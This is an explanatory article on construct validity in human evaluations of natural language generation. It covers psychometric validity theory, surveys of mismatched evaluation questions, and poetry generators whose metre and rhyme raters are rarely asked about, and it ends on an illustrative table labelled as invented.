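# Construct validity in human evaluation of generated text: do the questions match the task and the model?

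## Human ratings of generated text and what makes them valid

Natural language generation is the field of computing that develops software to produce text, such as summaries, translations, dialogue, stories and poems. For most of these, no formula can determine whether an output is good, because there are many good ways to summarize a news article or write a sonnet on a given subject. Researchers therefore assess these systems through human evaluations, which are experiments in which people judge or use the generated text. The people who answer questions about the text are called raters, and they may be experts, students or crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks through an online platform).

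A rating is useful only if it measures what the researchers think it measures. A team may define its task as writing sonnets in strict metre, build a component that controls metre, and then ask raters whether the poems are fluent. The raters can answer carefully and still tell the team nothing about metre. Psychologists call this a problem of validity. They developed most of the vocabulary for it from the 1950s onward, for tests of intelligence and personality, and these terms also apply to text with a few adjustments.

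### How an evaluation runs

Suppose a team wants to compare its new sonnet generator with an older one. It has each system write a sonnet on each of the same 50 subjects. Three raters read all 100 poems, without knowing which system wrote which, and answer "How fluent is this poem?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The team averages the 150 answers for each system, gets 3.8 for the new generator and 3.4 for the old, and reports that the new one writes more fluent sonnets.

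*Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) describes two common formats, in which raters either score texts one at a time or see several together and choose or rank them. Raters sometimes agree more when choosing, but their choices don't show absolute quality, since the preferred text may still be bad. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Among papers that reported the figures, the median evaluation covered 170 texts and used three raters. Yes-or-no judgements were the most common format, used in 26 percent of papers. Pairwise choices, Likert scales (a short row of graded answers) and numeric scales were each used in a little over a fifth.

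Human evaluation can take several forms. *Deep-speare* (2018), which presents a neural model of poetic language, metre and rhyme, showed crowdworkers a machine-written quatrain and a human-written one and asked them to guess which one a person had written. The model scored better when they guessed wrong more often. Researchers can also measure behaviour instead of opinions, for instance by timing how long people take to finish a task with a dialogue system. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, count both opinions and behaviour as human evaluation, provided that the experiment assesses some quality of the output.

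The quality that raters judge is called the quality criterion, and papers usually report it as a single word, such as "fluency". The evaluation question is the exact wording that raters saw. The two can easily fail to match. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, give three papers from 2020 whose fluency scores measure different qualities. One offers little beyond the word itself. A paper on poetry, by Van de Cruys, explains fluency as being grammatical and syntactically well formed, which is narrower, since a sentence can be grammatical and still read badly. The third adds that the text should follow correct logic.

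Often nobody outside the research team can check whether an evaluation asked the right question. Howcroft and colleagues examined 478 evaluations of single criteria, published over twenty years, and found that the paper left out the question or prompt in 311 of them. This omission matters because the framing of a question can change the results, as *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) notes from earlier experiments.

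Researchers who replace human raters with software face the same problem. An LLM judge is a large language model that researchers prompt to score text. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges appeared in 46 percent of generation papers in 2025, and human raters in 43 percent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compares how different teams prompted such judges for "fluency" on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters were told to consider the quality of individual sentences. One later team told its judge to consider the whole summary, including spelling and word choice, while another asked which of two summaries was more fluent "relative to the passage". Early work defended LLM judges mainly by showing that their scores correlate with human scores, so a flaw in the question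 given to human raters also weakens that defense.

### From problem definition to claim

Behind any evaluation of this kind lies a chain:

problem definition → method → evaluation question → claim

The problem definition is the researchers' statement of what the system must produce and what counts as success. For the sonnet generator, it might be to write fourteen lines on a given subject in iambic pentameter (ten syllables, alternately unstressed and stressed) and Shakespeare's rhyme scheme. The method is what the team built or changed, such as a decoding constraint added to an existing language model to discard any candidate word whose stresses would break the metre. The evaluation question was "How fluent is this poem?" The claim, in the paper's abstract, is that the constraint produces better sonnets.

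This chain is already broken in several places. The definition includes rhyme and a subject, but the filter controls neither. Any rhyme in the poems comes from what the underlying model learned from its training text, rather than from the team's work.

The evaluation question is about fluency, which the definition leaves out and the filter does nothing to promote. Even a filter that works perfectly may well lower the fluency score, because discarding words with the wrong stresses leaves the model with fewer natural phrasings. Evaluation questions should match what the researchers defined and what they modelled. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021) named the mismatch the Great Misalignment Problem.

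The team could ask instead, "How well does this poem keep to iambic pentameter?" That fixes the mismatch in wording, but raters who can't hear the metre may still judge a different quality. *Deep-speare* concluded from its crowdworkers' guesses that lay readers largely ignore metre when they judge poetry, and it used expert ratings for metre, rhyme, readability and emotion. *Shall I Compare Thee to a Machine-Written Sonnet?* (2018), a paper on another generator, took that result as a reason to insist on expert readers.

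Even if competent raters score the new generator higher on metre, this may not support the claim about the constraint, because the new generator may differ from the old one in other ways, such as having a stronger underlying language model. *How to do human evaluation* (Schuff, Vanderlyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two translation systems that differ in both architecture and training data, where a difference in ratings shows only the combined effect. The usual remedy is an ablation, which compares a system with the same system lacking one component. Here the team would run its generator with the filter on and off, keep everything else fixed, and have the same raters score both sets of poems.

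Even a clean ablation would support only the claim that the filter improves metre, not the broader claim that it produces better sonnets. Schuff and colleagues warn against hypothesising that one system is "better" than another without stating what better means. They call the step from a general idea to something researchers can measure operationalisation, and most disputes about validity concern that step.

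### What validity is

Anyone can count the lines of a sonnet, and a trained reader can mark its stresses with only occasional doubt. Researchers can't measure its creativity by counting, so they must infer it from what raters say or do. A quality that must be inferred in this way is called a construct.

A committee of the American Psychological Association introduced the term "construct validity" in the early 1950s. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl (1955), explain the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* and define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that is reflected in test performance. They give the example of an imaginary test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an examination. This correlation is enough to support using X to predict sweating, but not to show that X measures proneness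 to anxiety, because X might just as well measure academic ambition. Anxiety becomes the better reading if X also correlates with an established anxiety scale and with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with vocational aims.

The same is true of fluency scores. If one system averages 3.8 and another 3.4, those averages summarize raters' answers. Concluding that the first system writes more fluently is an interpretation, and raters may instead have preferred shorter poems or familiar subjects.

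A personality test measures the person who takes it, whereas a rater answers questions about a poem. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), covers this case by extending the idea of a score to objects, and his examples include the quality of artistic products. He also insists that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores and to what people do with them, not to the test itself. On his view, we cannot call a fluency question valid in general. The same answers might support a conclusion about grammar but not one about poetic skill, and they might mean something different from crowdworkers than from poets.

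Messick names two ways an assessment can go wrong. Construct underrepresentation means that the assessment is too narrow, as when a team asks only whether a poem is surprising and reports the answer as creativity, even though random words are surprising too. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores, as when raters reward a poem for containing "thee" and "thou". Messick acknowledges that people will disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Grammar is irrelevant to a rating of metre but may belong in a rating of overall quality. For text generators, the problem definition should settle such cases, but a vague definition leaves them unresolved.

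For Messick, construct validity is the degree to which evidence and argument support interpreting the scores as measures of the intended construct. He includes the social consequences of using the scores when judging validity. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, find this view far too complicated. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They therefore want validation research to study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how the attribute correlates with other attributes.

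Both views support much the same experiment for metre. The experimenter reorders a few words in a finished sonnet so that the stresses fall wrongly but the meaning stays the same, then checks whether the metre ratings drop. Borsboom and colleagues would want this because it tests the causal claim directly, and Messick also counts experimental manipulation among the more illuminating kinds of evidence. The views differ more on creativity. If "the creativity of a poem" is a loose name for several unrelated things, Borsboom's first condition fails and rewording the question cannot make the rating valid. A follower of Messick could still ask how well the evidence supports a particular, limited use of the score.

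### Kinds of evidence

Researchers usually distinguish between kinds of evidence for validity. One kind is content validity, which means that the questions fairly sample everything the researchers intend to assess. If a team defines its task by metre, rhyme and subject but asks only about fluency and emotional effect, its evaluation lacks content validity for that task.

Criterion validity is agreement with an accepted outside measure. "Criterion" here refers to that measure, not to a quality such as fluency. Crowdworkers' ratings of metre would have criterion validity if they agreed with a verse specialist's metrical analysis. Cronbach and Meehl call for construct validation where no outside measure is fully adequate, and creativity is clearly such a case.

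Convergent validity means that different ways of measuring the same quality agree, as when raters give lower scores for metre to poems in which a program counts more misplaced stresses. Discriminant validity means that measures of different qualities are distinguishable. If raters' scores for metre and grammar are almost interchangeable, both probably reflect how much the raters liked the poem overall.

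Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that researchers need both convergent and discriminant evidence, and proposed a test that is easy to apply to text. Scores for one quality from two different methods should correlate more highly than scores for two different qualities from the same method. For example, raters' metre scores should correlate more highly with the stress-counting program's scores than with the same raters' fluency scores. Campbell and Fiske found that psychological measures often failed this test. Ratings of people had long had problems, and they cite a 1920 finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. This was an early example of the halo effect, in which a general impression affects every separate judgement.

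### Reliability and reproduction

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives consistent scores, whatever the scores measure. A reproduction repeats an earlier evaluation to see whether it gives similar scores and the same conclusion. An evaluation can be reliable and have its results reproduced without being valid.

Suppose three raters who know nothing about verse must answer "How regular is the metre of this poem?" With nothing better to go on, they each give high marks to poems whose lines look equally long on the page. Their scores are reliable, because they agree closely with one another and give the same poems the same marks a week later. A second laboratory recruits three similar raters and reproduces the result, with nearly the same averages and the same ranking of the two generators being compared, even though both laboratories have measured line length rather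 than metre.

Chehbouni and colleagues link reliability to random error, which scatters scores from one measurement to the next, and validity to systematic error, which pushes scores in a consistent direction. A team can average away much of the random error by hiring more raters, but if thirty raters all judge line length, their average will only be a more precise measure of line length.

Conversely, a team may ask expert readers the right question but have them rate only ten poems from each system. Another ten poems could easily reverse the ranking, and a failed reproduction would then be due to the small sample, not the question.

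## The case for deriving questions from the task definition and the model

Mika Hämäläinen and Khalid Alnajjar, researchers at the University of Helsinki, argued in 2021 that a research team should base its evaluation questions on what it has said its system must produce and on the model it built to produce it. They came to this view from computational creativity, a field that studies programs doing things we would call creative if a person did them, such as making up jokes or improvising music. For the sonnet generator with its metre filter, their approach means asking raters about metre.

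### Jordanous's procedure

Researchers in computational creativity had long had trouble with the word "creative". Jordanous (2012), in *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems*, reviewed papers on 75 programs that their developers presented as creative. Only a third of the developers had assessed how creative their program was. Half the papers had no evaluation section, and a third did not clearly state what criteria the system should meet. Developers who did evaluate their programs tended to measure the quality of the output, which differs from creativity because a program can produce good music by copying a fine melody note for note.

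Jordanous proposed a procedure with three steps:

1. State what it means to be creative, first in general and then in the system's own domain, such as jazz.
2. Turn that definition into a set of separate standards.
3. Devise a test for each standard, run the tests and report the results.

Every test then traces back to something in the definition, so a reader who doubts the result can see whether the problem is in the test or the definition. Jordanous recommends starting from 14 components of creativity, including originality, value, domain competence and social interaction, but a team may use another definition if it states and justifies the choice. She found the components by identifying 694 words that were unusually common in academic papers about creativity, compared with papers on other subjects, and grouping words with similar meanings.

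To test the procedure, Jordanous compared four programs that improvise music. She first asked 34 people with a range of musical experience what creativity means in improvisation, and weighted the 14 components by their answers. Three components made up 41.3 percent of the total weight: communicating with other musicians, knowing the domain, and having some intention and emotional involvement. Three judges then rated each program on every component. GenJam came first, but the judges' criticisms were more useful than the ranking. For example, all three of Voyager's judges thought its music developed poorly, because the program regroups its simulated players every five to seven seconds and has no knowledge of larger structure. Voyager's developer could use this criticism to improve the program. Jordanous also surveyed 111 people, who judged the creativity of the same programs without a definition,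 and several of them asked for one.

*An institutional approach to computational social creativity* (2016) raises the possible objection that the procedure is too abstract and merely describes good practice in any empirical study. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, calls it an effective framework but not a practical method of evaluation. Both points are fair, since a team that follows all three steps must still write its own questions. But most of the developers in Jordanous's review had skipped this good practice, so it was worth spelling out. Ten years later, Kantosalo et al. (2022) were still advising researchers in the field to give an explicit working definition of creativity, saying that this makes the choice of criteria transparent.

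A more serious weakness is that a team can pick whichever definition its system already satisfies. Jordanous criticises Graeme Ritchie's earlier scheme for letting developers adjust the weights to favour their own program, but her procedure leaves them much the same freedom. Its only protection is that the team must write the definition down, so other people can criticise it.

### Why the method matters too

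Jordanous's procedure bases the questions on the task definition. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021) argue in *The Great Misalignment Problem in Human Evaluation of NLP Methods* that the questions should also match the method, and that the method should match the definition.

Many papers on machine translation never define translation. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar think this matters less as long as a program can score the result objectively. But when people evaluate the result, they argue, someone has to write the questions, and researchers who haven't defined the task have nothing to derive them from. They will probably ask about something that sounds relevant, such as fluency.

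Evaluation questions need to reflect what the model is meant to improve, as well as how the task is defined. Suppose a team adds a memory to a chatbot to stop it from contradicting itself, then asks raters how engaging the conversation was. The team could not tell from the ratings whether the contradictions had stopped or, if the ratings were low, whether the memory or something else needed fixing.

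Hämäläinen and Alnajjar also point out that GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019, could already produce good-sounding text of many kinds. If the stated task is only "generate a story", any system that outputs a readable story has succeeded, and a question about how well the story reads cannot separate the team's contribution from what a generic model would produce anyway. This point has become stronger as fluent systems have become the norm.

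They also conclude, more boldly, that high marks for a quality nobody modelled are a matter of luck and that mismatched evaluations cannot be reproduced. The basic argument doesn't depend on either claim. It requires only that the questions cover what the team defined and what it modelled, so the team can ask about overall quality as well.

### The survey of ten papers

To find out how common the problem was, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar looked at papers from the 2020 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which they describe as the field's most prestigious conference. They found 79 papers whose abstracts contained "human" and a word beginning with "evaluat" or "judge". They put these in random order and took the first ten that had used human evaluation, leaving out papers whose main contribution was a new automatic metric. Eight of the ten were about generating text.

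They asked five questions about each paper: how the researchers define the problem, whether the method follows that definition, whether the evaluation matches the definition, whether the evaluation matches what the method modelled, and whether it at least matches the general topic. They were fairly strict about definitions, so merely naming a topic such as poem generation did not count. Matching the general topic was easy, since asking how poetic a poem is would pass whatever the system had modelled.

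| Paper | Problem definition | Method matches definition | Evaluation matches definition | Evaluation matches method | Evaluation matches topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Theoretical | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Absent | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Machine learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Absent | No | No | No | No |
| 5 | Absent | No | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | Absent | No | No | No | No |
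| 7 | Mathematical | Yes | No | No | No |
| 8 | Theoretical | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 9 | Absent | No | No | No | No |
| 10 | Absent | No | No | No | No |

Six papers did not define their problem, and six failed even the lenient check on topic. Only Papers 2 and 3 had an evaluation that matched the method, and only Paper 3 passed every check. Three papers defined their problem but did not follow the definition consistently. Paper 1 cited a theory but ignored it in both the method and the evaluation. Paper 8 followed its theory closely when building the system, but not when evaluating it. Paper 7 defined its problem explicitly in mathematical terms and used a method that followed the definition, but asked raters about something else.

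The headline figure needs some care, because a paper without a definition automatically fails two of the checks. Neither its method nor its evaluation can match a definition that isn't there. Nine of the ten papers fail the check on whether the evaluation matches the definition, but six of those fail because they have no definition. Of the four papers that have one, three have a method that follows it and one has an evaluation that matches it. That is still poor, but four papers are very few to judge a field by.

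The better evidence is in the column for evaluation and method, where a paper can pass without a definition, as Paper 2 did. Eight of the ten papers failed that check, in the way the chatbot example describes. The sample is tiny. Even if we treat the ten papers as a random draw from all such work, two passes are compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar acknowledge that ten papers are few and call for a larger survey, though they think the sample fits the general state of the field.

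The coders also had to decide what counts as a match, and people could reasonably disagree about that. The authors give no figure for agreement between coders. As a courtesy, they named only Paper 3, so nobody else can easily check their decisions. They also mention that many of the papers did not report the questions that raters saw, so they presumably had to judge those papers by the name of the criterion alone. Some entries in the table could therefore be wrong, in either direction.

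Paper 3 passed all five checks, but it is an unusual case because its aim was not to build a better text generator. Mohankumar and colleagues were studying attention, a mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Attention was the problem, the thing they modified and the thing they evaluated, so the three could hardly differ. No paper about generating text passed all five checks. Research on generation may be especially careless, or the checks may be much harder to pass when the goal is a good story and the method is a change to one part of a large system.

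Passing the checks wouldn't guarantee a good evaluation either. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar remark that Paper 7's definition was very specific to its own implementation. A team could go further and define its task as whatever its program does, ask raters about exactly that, and pass every check. The evaluation would then test the program fairly, but readers would learn little from it about the task they care about.

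### The survey of 23 papers

In the same year, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021) also published a larger survey with a looser measure, *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems*. It covers papers on creative text generation that used human evaluation, twelve from the 2020 International Conference on Computational Creativity and eleven from the 2020 International Conference on Natural Language Generation. The systems generated puns, rap lyrics, six-word stories, headlines, image descriptions and many other kinds of text. For each paper, the survey records which criteria the researchers used and why they chose them.

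According to the survey's table, 15 papers gave no reason for their criteria and 7 gave one. The remaining paper, on a tool for improvised theatre, used no questions and relied on critics' reviews. The reasons in the 7 papers varied. The developers of a quest generator for text adventure games took their criteria from Margaret Boden's theory of creativity, so they asked about novelty, surprise and value. A team that built a rapping robot based its criteria on its own research questions. Another team built a program to change the style of a text and had raters judge the same qualities that its automatic metrics measured.

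Three of the seven papers justified their criteria by citing earlier research. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar checked those references and found that the choices were not explained there either. Two of the three papers had borrowed the same poetry questions from a 2012 paper, and one of the three was Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's own. That leaves only four of the 23 papers with a substantive reason for their criteria.

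The survey also found that researchers did little with their ratings. The papers reported the scores and which system had won, but Hämäläinen and Alnajjar found none that used the ratings to work out a concrete improvement to the system. They make a partial exception for their own paper on poems in Finnish dialects, where they learned something about evaluation because two evaluations gave opposite results.

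Their explanation is that the questions don't match the systems. Several of the papers had raters score headlines for relatedness and funniness. If a system has no component that models funniness, its developers cannot know what to change when the score is low. This explanation is plausible, but the survey doesn't establish it. The seven papers that gave reasons for their criteria reported no improvements either, so the survey can't show whether better-justified criteria lead to improvements. Improvements may also go unreported because conference papers are short, or because authors prefer to end on a good result and fix the system later.

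Jordanous's comparison of music programs is better evidence that specific questions produce usable criticism. But the judges had information about how the programs worked, and one remarked that the paper about Voyager was more sophisticated than Voyager itself. Such information made it possible to trace a fault to a five-second timer, which a rater who sees only a headline could not have done.

### Concrete questions

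In their survey, Hämäläinen and Alnajjar first advise defining what the system should do, as precisely as possible, before building it, and then deriving the evaluation questions from those goals. They also recommend testing the questions in person before paying for a large study, using more than one kind of evaluation, and publishing the exact wording. Their most distinctive advice is to make the questions concrete.

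Hämäläinen and Alnajjar give the example of the pun "Becoming a vegetarian is a big missed steak." If a team asked raters, "Is this humorous?", some might say yes because they enjoy a dig at vegetarians, and the team would wrongly conclude that its program makes good puns. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar would rather ask whether the line is humorous because "missed steak" sounds like "mistake". The program was designed to produce that wordplay, so a yes is evidence that its method works. They point out that people try hard to find meaning in anything written in their own language, and so credit a program with things it wasn't designed to produce.

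A question like this need not take much extra work, because a program that makes puns by swapping words already stores both words and can put them into a template. But the question explains the joke, so the answers cannot show whether readers would have noticed the pun by themselves. A "no" is also ambiguous, since the rater may mean that the line isn't funny or that it is funny for some other reason. It would be safer to ask raters first what, if anything, they find funny, and then ask the specific question.

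The two researchers arrived at this advice after two experiments with film titles. *A Master-Apprentice Approach to Automatic Creation of Culturally Satirical Movie Titles* (Alnajjar and Hämäläinen, 2018) presented a system that rewrites titles as jokes about Saudi Arabia. The system imitated a Twitter trend that began when the country announced the end of its ban on cinemas. One of its outputs was *The Hobbit: An Unexpected Desert*.

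The film-title study followed Jordanous's steps closely. It took its general definition from Simon Colton, who proposed that a creative system must show skill, imagination and appreciation (roughly, the ability to judge its own work). It then defined each of these for film titles. Skill, for instance, required that people could still recognise the original title and that the new one made a joke satirising Saudi Arabia. The study derived nine statements from these definitions, such as "The title is humorous" and "The joke in the title sounds familiar". Twenty Arabic-speaking raters judged each of 100 titles by responding to each statement on a five-point scale.

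Raters recognised the original in about three-quarters of the titles, but saw a connection to Saudi Arabia, or criticism of it, in fewer than half. They also found most of the jokes familiar and obvious. The authors concluded that the system had produced creative titles but needed more work. They were confident in the approach, and had offered their definition to make the evaluation as objective as possible.

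Even this careful set of statements did not fully match the method. One was that the joke "makes sense in the context of the original movie", but the program had no information about what any film was about. It checked only how closely the new word was related to Saudi Arabia, and the authors admitted that this fell short of their definition. Another was that the title is critical of Saudi Arabia, but the program did not model criticism either.

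A question can't match both the definition and the method when a system does less than its task definition requires. Asking whether the joke fits the film matches the definition, and a low score would usefully show that the system does only part of the task. But by the standard of the ACL survey, the question doesn't match the method. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar would presumably want the team to improve the method or narrow the definition until the two agree. Until then, it seems better to keep the question and state plainly that no part of the system was designed to score well on it.

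Hämäläinen and Alnajjar became less confident after their next experiment, reported in *Modelling the Socialization of Creative Agents in a Master-Apprentice Setting* (2019). They switched to puns about food, such as turning *Beauty and the Beast* into *Beauty and the Beets*. A program that they call the master made puns by swapping food words into titles. They then trained four neural networks on different examples. One was trained only on the master's puns, and another only on puns that people had written in Instagram comments. The other two were trained on both sources and on some of their own output, but for one of them the master first filtered out the titles that didn't meet its criteria. The researchers again derived their statements from the definition, this time writing eight, and 35 raters judged each of 280 titles.

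When the authors read the titles, they thought that the network with the filtered examples was the most consistent and that the one trained only on human puns was among the worst. But two-thirds of the titles from the network trained only on human puns had an average humour score above 3 from the raters, against 57 percent for the network the authors preferred. The authors wrote that this made them doubt both their definition and whether the questions "really measure what they were designed to measure". In 2021, they decided that the questions had been too abstract and had let people read too much into the titles.

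The scores give that diagnosis some support. The paper reports averages for 14 groups of titles, divided by system and training examples. The averages ranged from 2.14 to 3.28 for "The title is related to food", but only from 2.82 to 3.16 for "The pun is surprising". Raters evidently saw differences between the groups in how related the titles were to food, but hardly any in how surprising the puns were. The groups may really have been about equally surprising, but we would also expect averages clustered around the midpoint if raters didn't know how to answer.

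One of the networks left *The Butterfly Effect* unchanged. A rater given a title like that would have had to rate how surprising its pun was, although it had none. The same network had the highest averages for keeping the original title recognisable, which is easy to do by changing nothing. So a concrete question can also mislead if a team reads its score in isolation.

Another explanation for the disagreement is that the raters were right. A network that has learned from jokes written by people may be funnier than one that has learned from a program's jokes. The researchers partly accept this, since they take the good scores of the network trained on human jokes as evidence that the master's puns were worse than human ones. When researchers and raters disagree, the fault may lie in the questions or in the researchers' taste. The definition still helped the researchers investigate the disagreement,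 because they could go back through it statement by statement. *Let's FACE it. Finnish Poetry Generation with Aesthetics and Framing* (2019), by the same researchers, uses more concrete questions to evaluate a Finnish poetry generator.

### Missing reasons and mismatched questions

Mei and colleagues, who coded 284 recent papers by hand, also recorded whether researchers had justified their choice of qualities for raters to judge. About half gave some justification, and a quarter cited prior work in support.

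The coding was deliberately lenient. A paper got credit for any reason, good or bad, even one for the design of the evaluation as a whole, so the share of papers with a good reason for each criterion must be lower than half. The coders also had some trouble agreeing. On yes-or-no items, three of them matched the lead authors' answers 81 percent of the time, a kappa of 0.51 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). This check covered only five papers and pooled all the yes-or-no items, so we can't tell from it how reliable the coding of justifications was.

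The difference between this half and the 7 papers in 23 from 2020 doesn't show that practice has improved. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar looked at creative text from two specialised conferences, whereas Mei and colleagues looked at long-form generation of every kind from several large ones, and the two teams counted different things as a reason.

The two figures also don't measure how often questions fail to match the method. Suppose the developers of the chatbot with a memory ask raters whether it contradicted itself, but never explain why they chose that question. The question matches the method, but the paper counts as having no justification. If they instead ask how engaging the conversation was and cite three earlier papers that asked the same thing, the paper has a justification, but the question doesn't match the method. The surveys of 2020 papers include both kinds of case. Paper 2 in the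 ACL survey had no definition, but its evaluation matched its method, and the borrowed poetry questions came with a citation but no reasoning.

A missing reason is still a fault, because readers have to guess whether the researchers thought about the choice or copied it. But counting mismatches requires comparing what each team set out to do, what it built and what it asked. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar did this for ten papers. Mei and colleagues were studying what researchers report, so they did not attempt the comparison for their 284 papers.

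Mei and colleagues partly agree with Hämäläinen and Alnajjar about what researchers should do. They say that studies with different aims should use different evaluations, and that researchers should explain any new criterion and how they measured it. But they worry more than Hämäläinen and Alnajjar do that so much variety makes it hard to tell whether two studies measured the same construct.

### The restatement of 2025

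*From NLG Evaluation to Modern Student Assessment in the Era of ChatGPT* (Hämäläinen and Leiviskä, 2025) extends the idea from text generation to grading at a Finnish university. The intended learning outcomes correspond to the problem definition, the student's learning to the method, and the grade to the evaluation. Because a teacher who grades a polished essay may be grading ChatGPT's work, Hämäläinen and Leiviskä propose that teachers combine several kinds of evidence, including what students can apply, how they work over time and how they reflect on that work, instead of relying on a single piece of writing.

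Hämäläinen and Leiviskä summarize the original thesis faithfully but draw a broader lesson from it. In 2021 the advice was to ask raters about the output features that the system was designed to produce. They now say that evaluators of creative systems should attend to how the system produces its output, including its mechanisms and constraints. That revives an old dispute in computational creativity, which Jordanous describes. Ritchie argued for judging a program by its results alone, because that is how we usually judge people. Colton replied that in some art, such as conceptual art, the process is a large part of what we value.

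The two positions call for different evaluations. A reader can judge whether a pun works without knowing how the program works, but judging the process requires inspecting the program or reading an account of it. The crowdworkers who rate most generated text do neither. Hämäläinen and Leiviskä offer no new survey of text generation to support the change, and they base their claim that mismatch is widespread on the same ten papers from ACL 2020.

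## Poetry generation when metre and rhyme go unmeasured

Poetry is a good test of whether evaluation questions match the task and the model, because some of its requirements are unusually definite. Readers may disagree about whether a sonnet is moving, but they can all check whether it has fourteen lines and whether the first line rhymes with the third. Many poetry generators have a component that controls these formal features, yet their developers have often asked raters about other qualities.

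### Metre and rhyme scheme

Metre is a regular pattern of syllables. In English verse it is a pattern of stress, as in the iambic pentameter of "Shall I comPARE thee TO a SUMmer's DAY". Finnish generators instead measure the distribution of long and short syllables, and the Sanskrit metre Anushtubh requires 32 syllables and restricts which may be long or short.

A rhyme scheme uses a letter for each rhyme sound to show which lines rhyme. A Shakespearean sonnet usually follows the scheme ABAB CDCD EFEF GG, which has seven rhyming pairs across three quatrains (groups of four lines) and a closing couplet.

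Early poetry generators mostly followed hand-written rules. They counted syllables and looked up rhymes in a pronouncing dictionary, or filled stored sentence patterns with suitable words.

The metre filter in the sonnet example is a form of constrained decoding, which discards any word that would break the pattern. In 2016 Ghazvininejad and colleagues did this for English with a finite-state acceptor, a simple device that tracks the position in the line and accepts only words whose stresses fit there.

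In a third approach, neural networks learn the form from examples. *Deep-speare* trained its networks on 2,685 sonnets. One component learned to predict the ten stresses of a line from its letters. Another learned rhyme from the last words of real quatrains, without labels, on the assumption that each rhymes with one of the other three. To write a line, the system generates ten candidates and picks one, strongly favouring those that the stress component scores as most regular. It then redraws the end words until the rhyme component scores each intended pair as similar enough. The system writes each line backwards, because a model that writes from left to right can't tell which word will end the line. Structured Adversary, a 2019 system that *Evaluating Diversity in Automatic Poetry Generation* (2024) describes, trains a network that writes quatrains against one that tries to tell from the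 line endings whether a quatrain is real.

PoeLM and ByGPT5, which *Phun-Bench* (2026) lists among the later systems, take the desired metre and rhyme as input and write the whole verse in one go. A team can now also ask a large language model for a sonnet without modelling metre, although its problem definition may still require metre.

### An inherited questionnaire

*Corpus-Based Generation of Content and Form in Poetry* (Toivanen, Toivonen and colleagues, 2012) presented a program that writes Finnish poems on a given topic. The program takes an existing poem and replaces at least half of the words with others related to the topic, inflected to fit the grammar. Twenty people, mostly university students, each read 22 texts, half by human poets and half by the program. Nobody told the raters that a computer had written any of them.

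The raters first said whether each text was a poem. They then scored it from 1 to 5 on how typical a poem it was, how understandable it was, how good its language was, whether it evoked mental images, whether it evoked emotions, and how much they liked it. They accepted 81.5 percent of the program's texts and 90.4 percent of the human ones as poems. The human poems also scored higher on all six questions, with the widest gap in understandability.

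Toivanen and colleagues gave no reason for choosing these six questions, mentioning only that many earlier studies had evaluated poems for qualities like aesthetic appreciation and grammaticality. None of the questions is about metre, rhyme or alliteration, which suited the program because its developers had not yet dealt with sound and planned to add it later. It is harder to see why none is about whether the poem fits the topic, since they built the program to write about a topic the user chooses.

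In *Harnessing NLG to Create Finnish Poetry Automatically* (2018), Hämäläinen used the same questions for a different kind of generator, which fills in sentence patterns such as a metaphor or a rhetorical question. Because poetry is hard to evaluate objectively, it seemed better to Hämäläinen to borrow a metric than to invent one, and doing so would show how the new program compared with the old one. Hämäläinen warned, however, that the two sets of scores were not directly comparable because different people had rated the poems. The questions still fitted this program fairly well, since its aims were good grammar, a poem-like structure and coherent meaning, and the raters judged at least language quality and typicality.

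*Generating Modern Poetry Automatically in Finnish* (Hämäläinen and Alnajjar, 2019) described a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly makes many variants of a poem and keeps the best. It judged the variants by seven scores. Two measured how far the syllable counts and the pattern of long and short syllables differed from those of the original poem. Four counted full rhymes, assonance (matching vowels), consonance (matching consonants) and alliteration. The last measured closeness to a theme. Twenty raters then answered the questions from 2012, none of which corresponded to any of the seven scores.

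The poems averaged 3.60 for mental images, the highest of the six results, and 2.77 for liking, the lowest. Neither score shows whether raters noticed the rhymes that the algorithm had accumulated over 25 generations. The program scored higher than its 2012 predecessor on every question except language quality, but the two programs differed in so many ways that raters may have been responding to something other than sound.

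The questionnaire's typicality score doesn't show whether readers were responding to form. They may find a text more typical of poetry because it rhymes, but they may also be thinking of line breaks, old-fashioned words or a mention of the moon. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar's earlier paper is open to the complaint they made in their later survey, that researchers treat notions such as typicality as if people could score them accurately on a five-point scale, the way a program computes a metric.

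### An invented comparison

The following numbers are invented. Two systems each write ten Shakespearean sonnets. System A enforces metre and rhyme, and system B does not. Raters score fluency from 1 to 5, and a verse specialist marks every line and every rhyme.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean fluency | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Lines in metre | 126 of 140 (90%) | 42 of 140 (30%) |
| Rhyming pairs | 63 of 70 (90%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |

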